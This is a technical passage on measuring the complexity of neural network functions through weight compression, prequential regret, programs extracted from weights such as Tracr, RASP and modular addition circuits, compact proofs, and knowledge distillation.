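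Yang and colleagues also derive a bound on test error, but it is vacuous when training is deterministic. Their code has to specify which examples were used for training and which for testing, and this takes about 39,000 bits for 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. A random split has only about 2^39,000 outcomes, so none has a probability below about one in 2^39,000. A bound that allows for events this rare can't rule out even the outcome in which every test answer is wrong.

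The evidence for regret is therefore mainly experimental. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on samples of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, varying depth, weight decay, batch size and seed. Regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalization gap, the difference between performance on test and training data, whether they measured the gap in loss or in classification error. An estimate of the information in the weights about the training set had correlations of only 0.25 for loss and 0.08 for error.

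The correlations were also above 0.9 for 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100. Three of those networks had negative regret, which can't bound any code length. Yang and colleagues attribute the negative values to excessive weight decay, since these networks classified fewer than a quarter of their training images correctly.

The high correlations are less surprising than they appear, because regret would track the generalization gap whether or not it measures a description length. The network that codes each block of labels has not been trained on that block, so the regret per label is an average loss on unseen images minus the final training loss. The generalization gap in loss is the same difference for the final network. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a network trained on about 88 per cent of the labels coded the last block, which contained the other 12 per cent. Regret is still useful, because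 it requires no separate test set.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, test regret as a measure of complexity in a different way, by using it to predict which of several functions a network will learn. The network has to classify images of handwritten digits as below or above 5. The digit's colour and a small watermark from a bank of random patterns also give clues to the answer. For each of the three features, the researchers trained networks on data in which only that feature was informative, and took the regret as the length of the corresponding model. They then added the bits still needed to encode the labels and calculated the number of examples at which a different feature gives the shortest total.

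They then trained networks on data sets of many sizes to find where the networks actually switched. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. A larger bank of watermarks, which takes more bits to learn, delayed the switch to the watermark feature.

So regret can rank functions by the order in which they become worth learning. It measures how easily one architecture and training method can learn a function, which may not match the length of the function's program. Parity has a one-line program, but its regret is large for a network that needs many examples to learn it. Marty and colleagues also point out that pretraining lowers the description length, because the network has already learned part of the structure.

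### The index of a random draw

A shared random seed can also shorten a description without repeated training. Hinton and van Camp's scheme recovers bits only if the message includes the labels, so it does not produce a short file for the weights alone. Havasi, Peharz and Hernández-Lobato (2018), in *Minimal Random Code Learning*, solve this by sending the index of a random draw, as in the code for P(f). They train a distribution Q of acceptable weights, as Hinton and van Camp did, and measure its divergence from an agreed distribution P. If the divergence is D bits, the sender uses the shared random generator to draw 2^D sets of weights from P. The sender then picks one at random, favouring those more likely under Q than under P, and sends its index, which takes D bits.

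The number of draws grows exponentially with D, so Havasi and colleagues split the weights into random blocks. For LeNet-5, each block has a budget of 20 bits, or about a million draws. After fixing one block, they keep training the rest so that the remaining weights can compensate for a poor choice. They also force groups of weights in the largest layers to share values. Their smallest LeNet-5 takes 1.52 kB, about 12,000 bits, so it needs about 600 blocks and 640 million draws instead of 2^12,000.

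That network misclassifies 0.96 per cent of the MNIST test digits, compared with 0.7 per cent for the 1,720 kB original. A 3.03 kB version matches the original's accuracy. The method also compressed VGG-16, a larger network for CIFAR-10, from 60 MB to 384 kB with almost no loss of accuracy, or to 135 kB with the error rising from 6.5 to 10 per cent.

A random number generator produces all of these weights except the shared values. Given the generator and the architecture, the smaller LeNet-5 can still be described in about 0.03 bits per weight, and the total length of that description bounds the complexity of the function the network computes over all inputs.

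### Random weights that never change

Training can also leave the random weights as they are and learn only which of them to use. Ivan and Florian (2020), in *Training highly effective connectivities within neural networks*, give each fixed weight a trainable number and keep the connection only while that number is positive. In a second version, the number decides the sign of the weight instead. (For the gradient, they ignore the on-off step, much as Lotfi and colleagues ignore rounding.)

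On MNIST, a fully connected network with ordinary training classified 97.96 per cent of test digits correctly. Learning only the connections gave 98.05 per cent, and learning only the signs gave 98.14 per cent. With an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, both methods did worse than ordinary training, which gave 90.45 per cent, compared with 87.47 per cent for learned connections and 87.85 per cent for learned signs.

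A seed generates the weights, so the description consists of the seed and one bit per connection. If all weights in a layer have the same magnitude and training chooses their signs, the seed is unnecessary. Ivan and Florian suggest that this shorter program may explain why large networks generalize, but their MNIST network does not support that. It has 266,200 connections, and training removed about 45 per cent of them. Because the kept and removed connections are nearly equal in number, the list of which were kept can hardly be compressed. It takes about 264,000 bits, more than the 199,000 bits of the training labels.

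They also trained the same network with a penalty for removing connections. It then removed fewer than 8 per cent of them and still got 96.8 per cent of the test digits right. Listing the removed connections takes at most about 107,000 bits, which is fewer than the labels take but more than 25 times the length of their prequential code.

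## Networks whose short program is known

For most networks, nobody can tell how far a bound from compressed weights lies above the function's true complexity, K(f). Some small networks are an exception because researchers have a short program for what the network computes. In some cases, researchers generated the weights from the program. In others, they trained a network on a task with a simple solution and then looked for a program inside the weights. Either way, the program's length is an upper bound on K(f), and one can compare it with the length of a code for the weights.

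### Compiling a program into weights

*Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. A RASP variable holds one value for each position in the input. Elementwise operations change each value separately, as a transformer's feedforward layers do. To move information between positions, `select` marks which positions to read from for each position, and `aggregate` averages a variable over the marked positions. Together, these two steps correspond to an attention head.

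Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a standard transformer. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every position, and each layer reads from this list and adds to it. Tracr reserves separate entries in the list for each variable and translates each operation on its own. One of their examples has three lines and computes the fraction of symbols so far that are x:

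1. `is_x = (tokens == "x")` becomes a feedforward layer that works as a lookup table. It reads the symbol and writes 1 into the entry for `is_x` if the symbol is x, and 0 otherwise.
2. `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` becomes a matrix that scores every pair of positions. A position scores 100 if it is the current one or an earlier one, and 0 if it is later, so the non-zero entries form a triangle. A special symbol at the start scores 50, which matters only when no other position qualifies.
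3. `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` becomes a second matrix with a single non-zero entry, which copies `is_x` from the chosen positions into the entry for the result.

The attention head weights each position in proportion to e raised to its score. Positions that score 100 therefore share the weight equally, and the others get almost nothing. For the input x, a, c, x, the network outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

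The program has 95 characters, or 760 bits. The list for each position has 14 entries. Twelve describe the input, and the other two hold `is_x` and the result. If five of those 12 entries mark positions, a version for 1,000 positions has 1,009 entries. The table counts only the head's two matrices. Its last row is for a code that treats the entries of each matrix as independent draws.

| Description | 5 positions | 1,000 positions |
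|---|---|---|
| Program text | 760 bits | 760 bits |
| Matrices at 32 bits per entry | 12,544 bits | 65 million bits |
| Coded matrices | about 90 bits | about 1 million bits |

For five positions, the coded weights are shorter than the program. For 1,000 positions they are more than 1,300 times longer, because nearly half the entries of the scoring matrix are non-zero and the code does not exploit their triangular arrangement. The weights still have a short description, because Tracr can rebuild them from the program and the number of positions. K(θ) therefore exceeds the program's length by little more than the length of the compiler.

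Reserving separate entries for each variable wastes space, so Lindner and colleagues trained a matrix that compresses the 14 entries into six, keeping all other weights fixed. The smaller network did the task essentially as well. Its two head matrices have 72 entries instead of 392, but these entries are arbitrary fractions. At 32 bits each, they take 2,304 bits, about 25 times as many as the sparse originals. Making a network smaller can therefore lengthen its code while barely changing its function.

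The researchers also compressed a network compiled from a sorting program. The compressed network was nearly perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's. The original used a separate entry for each position a number could be sorted into, whereas the compressed network seems to store the target position as a single number. Compression can therefore change which program a network runs, even when the original program is known.

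Tracr's weights look nothing like trained weights, so they are an easy test for a compressor. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method for translating compiled transformers into ones whose weights are distributed like those from ordinary training. It also lists two collections of RASP programs, one of 121 and one of 86. Running a weight compressor on the translated networks would show how many more bits it uses than the known programs require.

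### The algorithm in the adding network

In the modular addition network, Nanda and colleagues found a program in weights that nobody had designed. The network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and compares the result with the angle of each possible answer. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113. The network's input vectors hold the sine and cosine of this angle. The attention and feedforward layers then combine the two numbers with the identity

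cos(wₖ(a+b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

and a similar one for the sine. The output weights apply such an identity once more, which gives each candidate answer c a score of

Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a+b−c))

Every cosine equals 1 when c is the correct answer. The network uses the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. With frequency 14 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is one less than 113. With all five frequencies and every coefficient αₖ equal to 1, the correct answer scores 5 and the same wrong answer scores 1.4.

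The evidence for this account is unusually good. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce the matrix that maps the hidden units to the scores with an error of less than 0.55 per cent of its norm. When the five frequencies are removed, the network does no better than chance. The formula explains 95 per cent of the variance in the network's 1.4 million scores, and replacing those scores with the formula's cuts the test loss by about 80 per cent.

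The formula takes 22 bits to choose five frequencies out of 56, 160 bits for five 32-bit coefficients, and a line or two of code. If only the answers are needed, this is no shorter than the 224-bit Python line, which the researchers could have written before training. But the formula also gives approximate scores, which the Python line does not. The shortest known description of the exact scores, including the 5 per cent of the variance that the formula does not explain, is still the training program with its seed, at perhaps 80,000 bits.

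Later work found that the algorithm is one of several. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls it the Clock and shows that some networks learn an alternative, the Pizza. In the notation of *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), a Pizza network simply adds the two points on the circle as vectors instead of multiplying their coordinates. By a standard identity, the sum of the vectors is

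2 cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The sum's direction depends on a + b, as required, but its length depends on a − b. If the two points are almost opposite each other on the circle, the sum is close to zero and carries little usable signal. Networks often run several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel. Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention can switch it abruptly from one algorithm to the other.

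The number of frequencies also varies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews results in which networks with one hidden layer and no attention used every available frequency (56 for modulus 113), while transformers used far fewer. It proposes a single abstract algorithm that covers these cases. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the original account from modular addition to other mathematical groups. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a network that generates images of the answers.

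These disagreements are about implementation, so the 224-bit bound holds for both a Clock network and a Pizza network, provided they answer every question correctly. In a simpler architecture, even the weights can have a short description. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives an explicit formula for weights that solve the task. Trained weights in this architecture are close to periodic but contain quite a bit of noise, which a code for the exact weights must include.

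### Extracting code automatically

Nanda and colleagues analysed their network by hand. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the process for recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a hidden state, a short list of numbers that serves as memory. Their method, MIPS, has four steps:

1. It searches for the smallest architecture that learns the task with perfect accuracy on a test batch of 65,536 samples, training each candidate from five random seeds.
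2. It rewrites the weights in a simpler form without changing what the network computes.
3. It groups the hidden states into clusters and labels the clusters with bits or whole numbers.
4. It looks for the simplest formulas that connect the labels, and writes them out as Python.

The second step simplifies weights that look random even in the smallest networks. If the hidden state updates linearly, one can multiply it by any invertible matrix and adjust the surrounding weights so that the outputs stay the same. For a state of five numbers, that matrix has 25 entries, or 800 bits at 32 bits each, none of which affects the function. Michaud and colleagues choose the matrix that makes the weights simplest, then round any weight that is within 0.01 of a whole number.

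One of the tasks given to MIPS is to output the sum of the last five numbers. Without the rewriting step, MIPS produced a program with starting values such as 198, −11 and 483 and updates that mix most of the variables. With it, the program starts from zeros, shifts each number by one place, and adds up the five. Both programs compute the same function, so the longer one would have given a needlessly loose bound on its complexity.

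In the binary addition task, 10,000 hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the output bit and the carry bit. MIPS tries every way of assigning bits to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. It rediscovered the usual method of adding column by column, and the researchers then used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof covers only the extracted program, and the evidence that the network matches the program still comes from test samples.

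MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model when Michaud and colleagues ran the comparison in January 2024, solved 30 from examples but failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. The 62 tasks exclude any that the researchers' networks could not learn perfectly, so MIPS's success rate of about half applies only to networks that already worked.

The 30 failures are at least as informative as the successes, since every task on the list has a short description. MIPS extracted addition modulo 3 but failed for modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. It also failed to find a program for the largest number seen so far, which takes one line of Python. The researchers trace the failures mainly to hidden states too noisy to label correctly and to networks that store information as continuous quantities, neither of which makes the function complex.

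In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) first rewrite an ordinary transformer as a program in a dialect of RASP, with a variable for each path that information can take through the layers. The rewriting is exact if a fixed linear step can replace layer normalization, which rescales the numbers at each position. The number of lines grows exponentially with depth, and a four-layer network that finds the most frequent symbol in a string becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines. The researchers then delete every part whose removal hardly changes the answers, and replace learned matrices with standard ones where they can. This reduces the four-layer network's program to three lines, as many as they got from a one-layer network for the same task.

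A three-line program can take many bits to describe, because a line may refer to a matrix of learned numbers or to a small neural network. In the sorting program that Huang and colleagues extracted, one step is still a learned function, which they interpret by looking at its inputs and outputs. A line takes only a few bits if a standard matrix, such as "select the position with the same symbol", replaces the learned one.

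*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) argues that functions with short RASP programs are easy for transformers to represent, and conjectures that transformers trained on short inputs for such tasks will also handle longer ones. To test this conjecture, Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of fewer than 50 symbols and evaluated them on inputs of 51 to 150. The table shows how many tasks gave a program.

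| Tasks | Network handled longer inputs | Network did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures in the last column to the networks, which they think probably rely on entangled heuristics. They may be right, but the method also misses simple programs, as the failures in the middle column show. It recovered programs for checking brackets nested at most 2, 4 or 12 deep, but not 3 deep, where replacing the layer normalization did not work. A rule for depth 3 is no more complicated than one for depth 4. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail on a network that implements a short program, though they consider this uncommon.

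Their standard for success also limits what a recovered program can show about the network. The program must match the network's predictions at every scored position for at least 90 per cent of randomly sampled inputs. As with rounded image networks, a list of corrections for the other inputs would be far too long, so the program's length bounds only the complexity of a function that resembles the network's on the sampled inputs.

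All of these networks are small, and the researchers chose their tasks because the tasks have simple solutions. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program, because its training text is so varied. They suggest it may contain short subprograms for particular tasks. One candidate is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copies the symbol that followed it.

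### Proofs instead of samples

A proof can show that a network follows a simple rule on nearly all inputs, without testing each one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head, no feedforward layers and, based on its layer sizes, 8,320 weights, which take about 266,000 bits at 32 bits each. The Python line `def f(*t):return max(t)`, which does the same task, takes 184 bits.

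The networks were right on an average of 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible inputs, so a typical network makes about 13,400 mistakes. Listing the inputs it gets wrong, along with its answers to them, takes about 238,000 bits, though a pattern in the mistakes could shorten the list. The 184-bit rule accounts for almost all of the network's answers, but describing every answer exactly with the rule and a list of exceptions takes nearly as many bits as storing the weights.

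Gross and colleagues found that the attention head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies the numbers it attends to. They used this explanation to prove lower limits on the network's accuracy. Each proof combines a calculation on the weights, which produces the limit, with an argument that the calculation is valid for any weights. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

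| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Best of the faster proofs | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof relies on a property of this architecture. If the network answers correctly for every simplified input made from the largest number, the last number and one other, it also answers correctly for the full input. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The faster proofs do not check three numbers together, but bound parts of the calculation separately, as if the worst cases of all parts occurred at once. This makes the proof another 16 times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. Among faster proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was tighter for networks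 that fitted the explanation more closely.

Any part of the weights that the explanation leaves out weakens the guarantee a proof can give. The matrix that scores pairs of numbers is almost entirely one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next. However, it is the product of several smaller matrices, each of which deviates slightly from a simple pattern. A proof that handles these deviations one by one has to assume that they reinforce each other, which makes the estimated error orders of magnitude larger than the real one and the guarantee worthless. The researchers found no way to rule out this reinforcement except by multiplying the matrices, which the proof was meant to avoid. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such deviations don't build up.

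Unstructured residue therefore adds bits to a weight code and weakens the guarantee in a proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a general way to measure how accurate and how simple an explanation is. A guarantee of 95.3 per cent means that the 184-bit program agrees with the network on at least that share of all inputs. Sampling could support this claim only with some chance of error. So far compact proofs have worked on a toy problem, and Gross and colleagues say that the method gave them no qualitatively new insights into the network.

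### Choosing a network by the length of its code

In these examples, researchers looked for a short program after training. One can also use the length of the weight code to choose between networks. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, tested this on strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, where the correct rule is to count. They built by hand a recurrent network with three hidden units that counts correctly for strings of any length, and compared it with ordinarily trained networks of the same size.

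Their code writes each weight as a fraction and spends more bits on larger numerators and denominators. The weight 2/5 takes 13 bits, 127 takes 19, and 0.387, which is 387/1000, takes 41. A penalty on squared weights is much larger for 127 (16,129) than for 0.387 (0.15), even though 127 takes fewer bits. The hand-built network uses 127 in many places to switch its gates fully on or off.

The researchers trained networks with 3,360 combinations of settings and picked the network with the lowest validation loss. Its training strings had at most 21 a's. It handled strings with up to 72 a's correctly, but from 73 on it accepted strings with one b too few. The table gives the lowest value of each objective in the neighbourhood of the two networks, with a penalty strength of 0.1 for objectives that include a penalty.

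| Objective | Hand-built network | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Loss plus absolute weights | 250 | 16.7 |
| Loss plus squared weights | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

The hand-built network gets every predictable symbol right in strings with up to 1,500 a's, while the trained one gets 77.3 per cent right. Their training losses are nearly equal, and both common penalties strongly favour the trained network. Only description length favours the hand-built one, which counts. Almost all of the 1,960-bit difference in description length comes from the weights. Another trained network, which had no early stopping, reached a slightly lower training loss than the hand-built one but got only 65 per cent right, so choosing the lowest training loss would have selected a worse network.

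Lan and colleagues built the counting network rather than finding it by minimizing its code, much as Shaw and colleagues took their short parity network from a compiler. They then checked that nearby weights have longer descriptions, but only on a grid of points along two random directions. They cannot rule out a network elsewhere that has a shorter code and counts badly. Gradient descent is of little use for finding shorter codes because the code length jumps with every small change in a weight. Their paper also summarizes work from 2022 in which Lan and other colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to minimize description length directly. For this language and several others, the algorithm found networks that were correct for strings of any length.

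## Distillation into a smaller network as an estimate of the function's complexity

When nobody can find a program in a network's weights, a researcher can still look for a smaller network that gives the same answers. Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. If the student succeeds and its weights can be encoded in few bits, that encoding is a short description of what the teacher does on the inputs given to both, even if the teacher's own weights take many more bits to encode.

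### What passes from teacher to student

The researcher runs the teacher on a collection of inputs, the transfer set, and trains the student to reproduce the outputs. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean set out the usual method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). It divides each of the teacher's scores z by a number τ, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(z_j/τ)

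Scores of 10, 5 and 0 give probabilities of 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005 at temperature τ = 1, but 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at τ = 5. A higher temperature therefore gives the student more information about the answers to which the teacher assigned low probabilities. Many researchers also train the student on the true labels, but an estimate of the teacher's complexity should use only the teacher's outputs.

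The student never receives the teacher's weights. Two teachers that compute the same function produce the same training data for the student, so shuffling or rescaling the teacher's hidden units, or adding idle ones with random weights, does not affect the student.

### The cost of disagreements

A student rarely matches its teacher on every input. Suppose there are N inputs and C classes, and the two networks give different answers on a fraction ε of the inputs. Someone who has the inputs and the student can recover all the teacher's answers from a list of corrections, so the answers take at most

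L(student) + N·H(ε) + εN·log₂(C − 1) bits

plus a little for the architecture, the decoder and the number of disagreements. Here H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) is the binary entropy. The middle term covers the positions of the disagreements, and the last term says which of the C − 1 other classes the teacher chose at each.

For 60,000 inputs, ten classes and 1 per cent disagreement, it takes about 4,850 bits to record where the student and teacher disagree and 1,900 to record the teacher's classes there, a total of 6,750 bits. If the student were as compressible as the LeNet-5 of Zhou and colleagues, at about 66,000 bits, the student and these corrections would together take about 73,000 bits, compared with 199,000 for a plain list of the teacher's answers.

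The corrections take 0.11 bits per input, so beyond about 590,000 inputs they would take more bits than this student does. A larger student that matched the teacher more often might then give a shorter total. The formula is a two-part code in which the teacher's answers are the data.

It bounds the complexity of a finite list of answers, not of the teacher's function on every possible input. If the researcher measures the disagreement rate ε on fresh inputs, the length of the student's code alone is also an upper bound on the length of the shortest program that matches the teacher on all but about a fraction ε of similar inputs.

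### Shallow students of deep teachers

Early work used distillation to test whether deep networks need their depth. Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, trained students with a single nonlinear hidden layer to match the scores of deep networks. For phoneme recognition on TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech, the teacher was an ensemble that averaged the scores of nine convolutional networks.

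| Network | Trained on | Parameters | Phoneme error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | labels | 12 million | 23.1% |
| Three hidden layers | labels | 12 million | 21.9% |
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | teacher's scores | 12 million | 21.6% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | teacher's scores | 180 million | 20.0% |
| Single convolutional network | labels | 13 million | 19.5% |
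| Ensemble of nine (teacher) | labels | 125 million | 18.5% |

The smaller student had a tenth of the teacher's parameters and did slightly better than a deep network of its own size. A network of the student's kind did worse when trained directly on the labels, so its training, not its capacity, had limited it. Ba and Caruana concluded that the complexity of a learned model is not the same as the size of the representation best used to learn it.

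The shallow students' parameter counts do not give a useful bound on the function's complexity, however. At 32 bits each, 12 million parameters take 384 million bits, about 46 times as many as a plain list of the teacher's answers for the 1.1 million training examples. On CIFAR-10, the students had more parameters than their deep teachers.

Ba and Caruana also report error rates rather than how often the student and teacher agree. Their best CIFAR-10 student got 14.2 per cent of the test images wrong and its teacher 11.0 per cent. The two could have disagreed on between 3.2 and 25.2 per cent of the images, so correcting the student's labels to match the teacher's would take between 0.3 and 1.6 bits per image.

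### A test-error bound for the teacher

In most compression experiments, a guarantee about test error applies only to the compressed network. Hsu, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization bounds via distillation*, use a simple student to prove a guarantee for the original teacher.

Let p be the probability that the teacher gives to the correct label, and q the probability that the student gives to it. Whenever the teacher is wrong, p is at most one half, so the teacher's error rate is at most twice the average of 1 − p. Since p can fall below q by no more than the difference between the two networks' outputs,

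teacher's error ≤ 2 × (average difference between outputs) + 2 × (average of 1 − q)

The second average involves only the student. If the student is simple, its average on the training data is close to its average on new data. The first average involves the complicated teacher, but measuring it requires no labels, so researchers can generate as many inputs as they like.

Artificial inputs do not follow the distribution of real ones, so Hsu and colleagues multiply the measured difference by R, the largest ratio of an input's likelihood under the true distribution to its likelihood under the artificial one. Half of their artificial inputs are uniformly random points, and half are training inputs with added noise. For smooth distributions, R is then 4 plus a term that shrinks to zero as the number n of training examples grows. If R were 4, an average difference of 0.01 between the outputs would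 add 8 percentage points to the bound.

For images, the extra term barely shrinks as the number of images, n, grows. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, it shrinks at best like 1/n^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of values in an input. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so halving the term takes 2^3,074 times as many images.

The bound also includes a term for the teacher's complexity, which shrinks as the number of artificial inputs grows. Standard bounds on the error rate of the networks in the study are about 10^15, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. If this term starts near that value and shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs, the number of inputs must grow by a factor of roughly 10^32 to bring the term down to 0.1.

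The experiments used ResNet8, a small image network, with test errors of 6.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 per cent on MNIST. Each student had the teacher's architecture, and the first started from the teacher's weights. Training minimized the difference between the student's and teacher's outputs plus λ times a measure of complexity based on the size of the student's weights. Hsu and colleagues then repeatedly doubled λ and trained a new student starting from the previous one, producing a series of increasingly simple students.

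At first the error rates hardly changed while the bound fell by a factor of nearly 10^10. The bound was still around 10^5, which is too large to be a usable guarantee. The students had as many weights as their teachers, so "simpler" refers to the magnitude of the weights, not the number of bits.

Hsu and colleagues trained six-layer networks with 64, 256 and 1,024 units per layer on MNIST and divided each network's margins (the gap between the correct class's score and the next highest) by its complexity. The distributions of these normalized margins were very different for the three widths before distillation but nearly identical after it, so the differences had come from the weights and not from what the networks had learned. In a second experiment, they randomized 25 per cent of the labels. The normalized margins after distillation were then much smaller than with the true labels, so distillation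 had not removed the effect of memorization.

*On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) instead bounds the student's generalization using the teacher's generalization and a divergence between the two training processes, so the bound is not evidence that the teacher is simple.

### Students that fail to match

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) examines how closely students match their teachers. It measures fidelity as the share of inputs on which the two networks give the same answer. The student often has the same architecture as the teacher, so it could match the teacher perfectly by having the same weights.

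The researchers trained LeNet-5 teachers on only 200 handwritten digits, so the teachers got about 15 per cent of test digits wrong. With enough transfer images, the students classified over 99 per cent of test digits the same way as the teachers.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, fidelity was much lower. ResNet-56 students agreed with ResNet-56 teachers on less than 80 per cent of test images, even with 50,000 additional synthetic images. When the teacher was an ensemble of five such networks, the best of many training methods reached 86 per cent agreement. Students of a different, independently trained teacher often agreed with the ensemble nearly as well as its own students did. Much of the agreement therefore came from both networks classifying the image correctly, and the students copied few of the ensemble's mistakes.

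To find the cause, Stanton and colleagues trained ResNet-20 students of ResNet-20 teachers and measured how often the two agreed on the transfer images themselves. Agreement was 79 per cent after 300 passes through the data and 83.3 per cent after 5,000. They then started students at a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. Training ended in a poor solution when the teacher's share was 25 per cent or less, but when it was 37.5 per cent, the student reached nearly 100 per cent agreement. Starting from the teacher's initial weights made no difference. A nearly perfect solution therefore existed, but ordinary training did not find it.

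The table converts these results into correction costs for 100 classes, where a plain list takes 6.64 bits per image.

| Teacher and student | Images compared | Agreement | Corrections per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, same architecture | transfer set with 50,000 synthetic images | 95% | 0.62 bits |
| Five ResNet-56, one ResNet-56 | test images | 86% | 1.51 bits |
| ResNet-20, same architecture | transfer images, 5,000 passes | 83.3% | 1.76 bits |
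| ResNet-56, same architecture | rotated, flipped and recoloured images | 60% | 3.62 bits |

The ResNet-20 student's corrections for 50,000 images take about 88,000 bits, yet a student with the teacher's weights would need none. So if a small student can't match a large teacher, perhaps no small network can, or perhaps training did not find one that can. A useful control is to first distil the teacher into a network of its own size. If that student also disagrees with the teacher on 17 per cent of inputs, a similar result for a smaller student is no evidence that the function is complex.

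*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement between student and teacher was always below 100 per cent. But across data sets of different sizes, students that agreed more with their teachers gained more accuracy from distillation. Stanton and colleagues had not found this correlation in self-distillation.

### Language models as teachers

For a language model, the divergence of the student's probabilities from the teacher's is a better measure than agreement on the most likely token, which ignores most of the output. This divergence is the average number of extra bits per token needed to encode text sampled from the teacher using the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. For N tokens, the student's code length plus N times the divergence replaces the correction formula. A divergence of 0.1 bits per token over a billion tokens adds 100 million bits.

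Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, distilled language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, using only the teacher's probabilities as targets. They found that the teacher's size and training affect a student's loss on real text only through the teacher's own loss, so a large teacher with little training and a small teacher with a lot produce equally good students if their losses are equal. This is what one would expect if the number of weights in the teacher does not itself affect the student.

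In all of Busbridge and colleagues' comparisons, the divergence between teacher and student grew as the teacher improved. Beyond some point, a better teacher produced a worse student, an effect known as the capacity gap. The researchers attribute the gap both to what the student can represent and to how well training can optimize it. Better teachers may compute more complex functions, but the growing divergence for a student of fixed size doesn't show this on its own, because it could also come from optimization.

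They do separate them in a simplified model, in which the target is a weighted sum of components and the student can represent only the first n. Because the total size of the teacher's weights is limited, a teacher that learns more than n components has to shrink the ones the student could copy. The student gets worse even though it finds the best possible imitation, so the failure here is due to capacity. In another experiment, on a synthetic task, they kept the teacher's width, and therefore its number of weights, fixed and gave it more training data. Its student again eventually got worse, because what the teacher had learned made it hard to imitate.

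The fitted formula assumes that an unlimited student can match any teacher, so its good fit is not evidence that one can. More direct evidence comes from students larger than their teachers. With moderate amounts of data, these students had lower loss than the teacher on real text, but with enough data their loss rose again until it matched the teacher's. Successful imitation would produce equal losses, though equal losses do not prove equal predictions.

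### The choice of student and transfer inputs

The size of the smallest successful student depends on its architecture. Ba and Caruana found that networks without convolution did badly on CIFAR-10 at any depth, so they gave their shallow students one convolutional layer. In a more extreme case, a single cosine unit can compute the parity of n bits, because cos(π(x₁ + … + xₙ)) is 1 for an even number of ones and −1 for an odd number. The usual construction with one layer of ReLU units uses about n units. The size of a large ReLU student trained on a parity teacher would therefore be a poor estimate of the length of the shortest program for parity.

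*Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) comes close to using student size as a measure of complexity. It studies how well a student can implement a function once training has converged, and how many neurons this takes. A two-step optimization procedure takes each student to the bottom of its basin, so training doesn't stop too early, but the solution in that basin may still be poor.

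Counting neurons or weights can also overstate what the student has to specify. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) gives a bound on intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent conditions that the student's weights must meet. For D inputs, one output, and one hidden layer with R units in the teacher and M in the student, it is at most

R(D + 1) + M + 1

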